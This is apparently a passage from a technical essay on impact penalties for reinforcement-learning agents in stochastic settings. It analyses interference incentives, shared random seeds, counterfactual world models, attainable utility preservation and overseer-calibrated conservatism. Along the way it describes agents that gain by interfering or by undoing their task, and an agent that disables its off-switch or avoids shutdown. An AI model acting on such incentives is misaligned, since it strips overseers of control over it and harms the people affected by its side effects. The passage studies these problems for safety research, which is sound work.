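Independent draws can also weaken the penalty for real damage. Suppose the room with the vase also has a carpet that ends up with one of 100 equally likely permanent stains, and each future task specifies both the stain and the condition of the vase. Two independent runs have the same stain only 1 per cent of the time. The tasks that need an intact vase then add up to 0.01 instead of 1, so the agent's incentive to avoid breaking it falls to a hundredth of what it was. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, note that nearly every state an agent visits in a stochastic environment is unique, which causes a related problem for measures based on which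 states the agent can reach.

### Chance inside the imagined future task

The failure can occur even if nothing random happens during the current task. To value a future task, the algorithm models both agents heading for that task's goal, and it again draws their outcomes separately.

In one example, the goal of a future task is behind a door. Half the time an agent gets through in one step, and half the time the door sticks and it needs five. With g = 0.9, the future task is worth 0.745 on average to an agent on its own. If the real agent and the reference agent both start at the door, the reward comes only when both have arrived. With independent draws, at least one of them gets stuck three quarters of the time, which lowers the average to 0.668. If the real agent propped its door open during the current task, only the reference agent could be late, and the average would rise back to 0.745.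 The real agent therefore gains by propping the door open.

The 2018 penalty avoids this second problem because it calculates each agent's average value before comparing them, and the averages are equal if both agents start from the same state. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of ways to limit an AI system's effects, therefore describes the two methods as equivalent only in deterministic environments. The discrepancy again comes from treating a function of an average as the average of the function. Here the function is the minimum of two values, and its average can be lower than the minimum of their averages.

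The 2020 paper's formula for the value of a future task can also be wrong in a stochastic environment. Krakovna and colleagues state, without restricting the claim to deterministic environments, that the formula solves an equation in which the real agent chooses its best action given the reference agent's position. But the formula is based on the route that would be best if the real agent were alone. Suppose one route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap, and another always reaches it in three steps. With g = 0.9, an agent alone prefers the risky route, worth 0.81, to the safe one, worth 0.729. If the reference agent needs three steps anyway, arriving early gains nothing, and the risky route is worth only 0.656. The equation then gives 0.729 and the formula 0.656. In a deterministic environment, the shortest route is the best choice in both situations,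 so the formula and the equation agree. The error does not affect the ceiling, which holds whatever route the real agent takes.

### The same calculation with a shared seed

Now let both runs use the same random seed, so that the visitor either knocks over the vase in both runs or in neither, unless the agent intervenes. The totals become:

| What the agent does | Visitor breaks the vase 10% of the time | Visitor breaks the vase 90% of the time |
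|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Stops the visitor | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Doing nothing again scores best in both columns, and it reaches the maximum possible score. The other scores have not changed. If the agent makes its own outcome certain, there is only one possible coupling of the two runs, so sharing the seed makes no difference.

The result follows from the original proof. For any one seed, the environment is deterministic, the agent following the baseline policy matches the reference agent step for step, and no policy earns more. The baseline policy is fixed before the seed is drawn, so the earlier transfer result for a single policy applies. Because the baseline policy is at least as good as every alternative under each seed, it is also at least as good on average.

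The seed must also cover the imagined future task. In the door example, sharing only the draws made during the current task would leave the incentive to prop the door open in place. When the seed covers the future task too, the door sticks for both agents or for neither, and leaving it alone is worth 0.745, the same as propping it open.

The agent prefers doing nothing to stopping the visitor by only 0.05 in the first column. This advantage comes entirely from the "vase broken" task, which the agent would delay by protecting the vase. On the "vase intact" task alone, the two options tie at 0.90. If no future task called for a broken vase, the agent would be indifferent between them.

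### Comparing distributions instead

A designer could avoid pairing runs and compare only how often each outcome occurs, as SafeLife, a test environment for side effects, does. SafeLife is a gridworld whose patterns grow and die by fixed rules, except near cells called spawners, which create new growth at random. Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 states after the end of a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, and average the contents of each square. They then measure how far the contents of one averaged board would have to move to match the other. Between two samples without an agent, this distance is zero in a deterministic level and small in a stochastic one, where it shrinks as more states are sampled.

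Each sample comes from a single run, which works because SafeLife's patterns keep collapsing and regrowing, so one long run passes through the typical states. This would not work for the vase, because in a single run it would be either intact all 1,000 times or broken all 1,000 times. Two runs without an agent would differ 18 per cent of the time, so a fair comparison would need many separate runs.

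Even with the exact distributions, the comparison can miss interference. An agent could stop every visitor and then break the vase itself at random 10 per cent of the time. The vase would be broken as often as before, so the distribution of its condition would be unchanged and the measured impact would be zero. But in 9 of every 100 visits, the agent would break a vase that the visitor would have left intact, and in another 9 it would save one that the visitor would have broken.

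Formally, comparing distributions creates no interference incentive here, since doing nothing already achieves the minimum impact of zero. But the agent isn't penalized for interfering either. If keeping visitors out helped even slightly with its task, it would do so and then break vases at the rate needed to match the distribution under doing nothing. With a shared seed, this policy scores 1.315, against 1.45 for doing nothing. With independent runs, both score 1.315, because that score depends only on how often each outcome occurs.

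Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a medical parallel. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it, and they make up 10 per cent of all patients. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors favour the first treatment for this reason, and that no method based only on outcome rates can express the preference.

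A more detailed state description can expose the substitution, because the distribution does change if the state records who broke the vase or that someone turned the visitor away. But too much detail causes the opposite problem. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider counting an AI system as low-impact if the likely future is the same whether or not anyone turns it on. They warn that an observer with unlimited computing power and full access to the future state might always be able to detect the system, however little it tried to do. A designer therefore needs a description detailed enough to reveal the substituted breakages but too coarse to register every displaced speck of dust.

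### The definition conditional on the seed

Krakovna and colleagues propose refining the definition so that an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy is not optimal from the starting state once the environment's random seed is fixed. In the vase example, what the agent should leave alone depends on whether this particular visitor was going to knock over the vase, so they want to compare the agent's effects with one specific alternative rather than an average over all of them. The auxiliary reward then also depends on the seed, because the seed determines the reference agent's state.

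They add that it is "unclear how this could be implemented in practice outside simulated environments". In the AXRP interview the following year, Krakovna said the method "doesn't quite work" in the stochastic case and called conditioning on the seed "not very satisfying". A simulator can save the state of its random number generator and replay the same visit with the agent standing still. A real visit happens only once, and recording more visits helps no more than a larger trial did in the drug example. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself determine what would have happened after a different action under the same hidden disturbance, however much data it has.

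The refinement also leaves open whether the imagined agents in the future task may use the seed. If they may, they can foresee every gust on the windy ledge and lean into it. An agent that removed a handrail would then lose no auxiliary reward for future tasks that involve crossing the ledge, although a real agent might need the rail. This problem is avoided if both imagined agents follow one policy that does not use the seed. The proof still works because two agents that start in the same state with the same draws arrive together.

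### Whether it is still the same concept

The old and new definitions agree in deterministic environments, where there is effectively only one seed, but differ in stochastic ones. The new definition still preserves the idea behind the old one, that an agent without a task should let events happen as they would have anyway.

Under the original definition, an incentive exists only if some policy earns more than the baseline on average, whereas the refined definition requires only that some policy could have beaten the baseline for some seed. For example, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for an intact vase, minus 0.5 if the agent blocks the visitor, and the baseline is to do nothing. If the visitor has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase, doing nothing earns 0.9 on average and blocking earns 0.5, so there is no incentive under the original definition. But for the seeds in which the visitor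 would break the vase, blocking earns 0.5 and doing nothing earns 0, so there is an incentive under the refined definition.

It is debatable whether this should count as an incentive. An agent that cannot tell which visitors are clumsy cannot act on it, so arguably the agent has no incentive. But the agent might later learn to recognize clumsy visitors, and it would then gain by blocking them. The refined definition is useful as a warning about better-informed agents but too strict as a description of what the present agent will do.

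The larger change is that the refined definition uses not only the transition probabilities, as the original does, but also a coupling between outcomes with and without the agent's action, which an MDP does not contain. Suppose the agent greets the visitor and the chance of breakage stays at 10 per cent. If the same visits end in breakage with or without the greeting, the agent scores 1.45, as it does for doing nothing. If breakage with the greeting is independent of breakage without it, the agent scores 1.315. If the greeting shifts all the breakages to other visits, the agent scores 1.30.

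Doing nothing is optimal in all three models, so the repaired theorem does not depend on which one is right. The penalty for any other action can depend on the model, though, and this matters once the agent has a task. In a model where any action redraws the random outcomes that affect the visitor, even a greeting is penalized, so the agent has an incentive to do nothing. Krakovna discussed a similar difficulty on AXRP, which she called butterfly effects, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. An agent could use these effects to get what it wants if the reward ignores them, but it may behave strangely to avoid them if the reward penalizes them. She leaned towards discouraging them but had no settled answer.

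Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer to compare average outcomes rather than make comparisons of this kind, partly because no trial can reveal the coupling. They also show that counting the people whom a treatment makes worse off can rank treatments in a circle. In their example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as going untreated for latent tuberculosis, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, but going untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds of patients.

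The circle arises because each comparison uses a different baseline and ignores how much better or worse each patient does. The seed-based reward keeps one baseline and gives every policy a single average score, so it cannot rank policies in a circle unless the designer changes the baseline. The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Average outcomes can be measured, but by that standard the agent that stops visitors and breaks one vase in ten has done no harm. A designer who disagrees has to rely on a model of what each visitor would have done if not stopped.

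## Ways to repair the comparison, and what each one assumes

A designer who needs to know what each visitor would have done has three main options: replay the visit in a simulator, train a model to predict the alternative outcome, or redefine the penalty to compare only averages.

### Replaying a simulator's noise

Replaying each visit with the same random draws removes the interference incentive, but only a simulator can do it. The agent needs the auxiliary reward only while it is learning, so it could learn in the simulator and then follow the finished policy in a real room. For this to work, the simulator's outcomes must have the right probabilities, which the designer can check against records of real visits. Its random draws must also affect the outcomes of different actions in the way that real chance does, which those records cannot confirm.

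As in the traffic example, the comparison also depends on which draw is assigned to which event. Kim and colleagues number the draws by time step. If the agent delays the visitor by one step, the visitor gets a different draw, so even a harmless delay changes the randomness in the comparison.

### Learning to predict the alternative

An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A counterfactual world model also receives a record of what happened and predicts what a different action would have led to under the same noise. Kim and colleagues train such models in two ways.

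The first way is to train the model on pairs of transitions with the same noise but different actions, so that it learns to predict one from the other. This requires a simulator or some other source of paired data.

The second way needs only ordinary recordings. It uses a diffusion model, which turns an image of pure noise into the next video frame in small steps, guided by the recent frames and the action. Running these steps backwards from the recorded next frame recovers a noise image that would have produced it. The model then generates the alternative frame from that same noise image, using a different action.

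They tested the second way on Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur has to jump, duck or stand still to get past obstacles. The obstacles appear at random whatever the dinosaur does. The diffusion model learned from 150,000 recorded decisions. The table compares the frames it generates from recovered noise with those it generates from fresh noise.

| Measure | Recovered noise | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
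| Pixel error in reproducing the actual frame, given the actual action (scale 0–255) | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Pixel error where a new obstacle enters, given another action | 2.34 | 9.57 |
| Distance from real frames (FID, lower is better) | 15.94 | 37.72 |
| Unneeded change from the actual frame (latent divergence, lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.327 |
| How well a classifier can identify the action from the frame (1 is perfect) | 0.999 | 0.993 |

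Recovered noise and fresh noise both show the effect of the action almost perfectly. Recovered noise is better mainly because it keeps the obstacle that actually appeared, whereas fresh noise often produces a different one.

Kim and colleagues then used the alternatives to train players. The learner compares each run's score with the average of three others started from the same state, and makes the actions in the better runs more likely. The table gives the percentage of obstacles hit and the average number of decisions before the first collision, with standard deviations over 15 training runs.

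| Source of the other runs | Obstacles hit (%) | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, independent noise | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Real game, same noise | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Learned model, independent noise | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Learned model, recovered noise | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The spreads matter more than the averages here. If 14 players hit about 3.6 per cent of obstacles and one hit about 59 per cent, we would see an average of 7.31 with a standard deviation of 14.21. So sharing the noise may mainly prevent an occasional failed training run rather than improve the typical player. Proximal policy optimization, a standard learning method that uses no counterfactuals, also reached 3.27 ± 0.86 per cent.

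### Why a result about learning does not settle the penalty

A learned model may have the wrong coupling. Kim and colleagues prove that their learner's updates still point in the right direction on average, as long as the counterfactuals are exact for any one causal model consistent with the MDP.

The reason is that the method's average update doesn't depend on the joint behavior of two runs. The method multiplies each run's score by a term that depends on that run's own actions, and the average of this product depends on that run alone. It also subtracts the other runs' scores, but their chance outcomes carry no information about how this run's actions were picked, so subtracting them doesn't change the average update. The coupling affects only how much the updates vary.

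The future task reward depends on the joint behavior of the two runs, because it rewards an intact vase only if the vase survives in both. Greeting the visitor, for example, scored from 1.30 to 1.45 depending on the coupling. A counterfactual world model could therefore train an excellent player and still score the greeting wrong by as much as 0.15. Bounds over all couplings would show how large this uncertainty is but would not remove it.

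Doing nothing still earns the maximum under every coupling, because when an agent does nothing, an exact counterfactual model always predicts the state the agent actually reached. The first row of the image table shows how close a learned model comes to this.

Small errors can restore the incentive to interfere, though. Suppose the model gets the condition of the vase wrong in a fraction e of cases where the agent did nothing, but still predicts a 10 per cent chance of breakage when the agent stopped the visitor. Doing nothing then scores 1.45 − 0.95e, and stopping the visitor still scores 1.40. The agent gains by interfering once e exceeds about 5 per cent. In Kim and colleagues' test, which generated eight decisions in a row, 9.9 per cent of frames had a missing or invented obstacle. Doubling the number of inversion steps cut this to 3.9 per cent and nearly doubled the running time. Error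 rates for vases may differ from those for game obstacles, but a rate of 9.9 per cent would be high enough to give the agent a reason to interfere.

A record may also contain no trace of the noise. If the agent turns the visitor away at the door, nothing afterwards reveals whether the visitor would have stumbled. Kim and colleagues call such noise hidden, and their model can then give only the 10 per cent chance. They leave out hidden causes that persist over time, such as a visitor who is clumsy on every visit.

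### Comparing expected values at each step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that needs no coupling. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and from then on does its best to achieve goal i. The penalty for an action is

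penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus this penalty, multiplied by a weight and divided by a scaling factor.

Doing nothing always has zero penalty, and no action can have less:

- penalty(s, nothing) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, nothing) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| = 0;
- penalty(s, a) ≥ 0 for every action a, because it is a sum of absolute values.

This proof does not assume a deterministic environment. Each Qᵢ(s, a) is an average over possible random outcomes, so it is a single number in a stochastic environment too. An agent without a task therefore cannot do better than doing nothing at every step, so there is no interference incentive. The proof holds even if the agent's estimates of Qᵢ are wrong, because it subtracts each estimate from itself.

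But the agent must average before it subtracts. Suppose, in the vase example, that a visit lasts one step. As before, the two future tasks are worth 1 and 0.5 if the vase is intact, and 0 and 1 if it is broken. The table shows the penalties when the agent compares averages and when it compares two separately drawn outcomes.

| What the agent does | Averages, visitor breaks vase 10% | Averages, visitor breaks vase 90% | Separate draws, 10% | Separate draws, 90% |
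|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Stops the visitor | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Breaks the vase | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

With separate draws the agent would again prefer to stop the careful visitor, or to break the vase before the clumsy one does. A programmer would accidentally reintroduce this problem by estimating the penalty from one simulated future per action.

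A penalty based on averages misses any change that leaves them equal. Like a comparison of distributions, it misses an action that only replaces the visitor's 10 per cent risk to the vase with an equal risk from the agent. An action can also turn a certain value of 0.5 for some goal into an even chance of 0 or 1 without any penalty for that goal. With a varied enough set of goals, the penalty would detect this change because the average for some other goal would change.

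Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version avoided the unwanted side effect in all five. A variant that compared the agent's options with those in the starting state blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. Another variant, which compared the agent's options with those it would have had if it had never acted, rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

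### The open door

The full version avoids putting the vase back because it uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the present state onwards. Whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the new default. This prevents the agent from undoing its own task but also removes its reason to clean up after itself.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. After the agent opens the front door, the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the door open.

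Suppose the wind breaks the vase only 10 per cent of the time. Closing the door then has a penalty of 0.15, the same as stopping the visitor, because the method does not distinguish a risk that the agent created from one that was there anyway. If the agent also looks ahead when it opens the door, it receives a penalty of 0.15 at that point for the risk to the vase. Its total penalty is then 0.15 if it leaves the door open and 0.30 if it closes it.

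Looking ahead means simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing after its present action. Without this, the penalty can miss delayed effects almost entirely, because each Qᵢ assumes that the agent starts pursuing goal i at the next step. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent, whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on, will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately has a penalty of 1, because the agent could still disable it one step later. Compared with being switched off, the difference is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

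A baseline that runs from the start of the task correctly gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the reference agent never left the house and its vase is intact. However, the agent may also undo what its task achieved, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains done, so that it would lose reward by undoing it.

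Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such a reward could outweigh the penalty for real damage, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent rewarded for as long as its task stays done would gain by avoiding shutdown. They suggest using a causal model of the environment to separate the effects of the completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps towards it, which it may undo. They had a version of this method only for tasks with a distinct goal state.

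Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it stopped steering, yet doing nothing gets zero penalty in the two-line proof.

### Calibrating the penalty

The weight on the penalty still has to come from somewhere. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts it after each decision. In place of expected rewards it uses scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalizes an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action. The designer picks a target rate of harm α and a step size η, and the weight λ changes by

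new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5 per cent, one harmful action raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

Let Λ be a weight so high that the agent always chooses the baseline action. If that action never does harm, the average loss over the first n decisions is at most

α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight. To see why, add up all the changes to λ. Their total is η times the amount by which the summed losses exceed nα. But λ can never rise above Λ + η, because beyond Λ the agent does no harm and the weight falls. With Λ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the possible excess over the target is 11 percentage points after 100 decisions and 1.1 after 1,000.

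This guarantee holds on every sequence of events and uses no probabilities. Like the single-policy proofs described earlier, it carries over to stochastic environments because the rule for λ depends only on losses that have already occurred.

The measured rates of harm were close to the targets. On 300 coding tasks, where harm meant choosing a patch with a planted security flaw, targets of 5, 10 and 20 per cent gave rates of 5.0, 9.7 and 17.0 per cent, compared with 55 per cent without the penalty. At those targets, the agent solved 14.3, 15.3 and 17.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 12 per cent for the baseline and 29 per cent for the unrestricted agent. In a text-based adventure game with 100 decisions per run, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent gave rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent.

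The assumption of a harmless baseline is hard to apply to the room with the vase. If every broken vase counts as harm, doing nothing has a 10 per cent loss rate and the theorem does not apply. If only vases broken because of the agent count, someone has to decide which ones those are, which again requires working out what would have happened otherwise. The theorem also requires every action other than the baseline to have a positive penalty. An action that only replaces the visitor's risk with the agent's own has no penalty, so no weight on the penalty would prevent it. Because the method controls a long-run rate, the paper advises against relying on it for very rare catastrophes.

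### Chaotic environments

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until they change almost everything. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the agent is penalized for departing from one particular alternative history, nearly every action counts as a large impact. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent does nothing. Lowering the weight until the agent acts may also make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage. The greeting that changes the visitor's random outcomes is a small example of this problem.

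Attainable utility preservation avoids this problem only to the extent that the agent cannot predict what will happen. An agent that cannot predict the visit assigns the vase a 90 per cent chance of survival with or without the greeting, so the penalty is zero. An agent that could foresee every detail would know whether the greeting changes the outcome of this particular visit. The greeting would change the outcome 18 per cent of the time, with a penalty of 1.5 each time, or 0.27 on average. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the pressure towards inaction to be stronger for agents that predict better. They reject limiting the agents' predictions, because an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them.

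Describing the world more coarsely helps only up to a point, because small disturbances eventually change large things such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead. The penalty would measure how far the distribution of future states under the agent's actions differs from the one under the baseline's, averaging over all outside disturbances. The greeting would then incur no penalty even for a very capable agent, provided the averaging also covers details the agent could have predicted. They knew of no penalty that worked this way, although SafeLife's score for side effects compares distributions similarly and, like their proposal, fails to detect substituted breakages.

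Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that none of the leading methods is ready for chaotic or partly hidden environments, because errors accumulate when an agent simulates the future. They consider the future task reward the worst affected, since its reference agent has to be simulated from the start, while a stepwise baseline restarts at each step. They offer arguments rather than experiments. Their objection is strongest against methods that need one exact alternative history, because a method based on averages needs only the right frequencies. They accept that attainable utility preservation should work wherever an agent can learn the expected values.

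Experiments on simple chaotic systems suggest that rerunning a history with inferred noise soon gives inaccurate results. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) simulated the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. They inferred the noise from imperfect measurements, changed the starting point by 0.0001 and reran the system with the inferred noise. Even with the true equations and parameters, the reruns left the reference path after about 500 steps. They left it after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the plausible range. The same methods reconstructed the actual history well, so a good fit to the record did not indicate that the reruns would be accurate. A population growth model that is not chaotic stayed close to its reference path when the parameters were known or only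 slightly wrong.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to recover the noise. Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path without noise, so in a chaotic system even a rerun with perfectly recovered noise would have drifted away from it.

Chaos interferes less with the comparison when the agent cannot influence the chaotic part. Kim and colleagues open with a planet whose three suns move chaotically and bring deadly heat at unpredictable times. Someone who took shelter a day late can use the recorded motion of the suns to work out whether going earlier would have helped, because taking shelter does not affect that motion. The comparison is harder with a visitor who reacts to a greeting, because the record covers only how the visitor behaved after being greeted.
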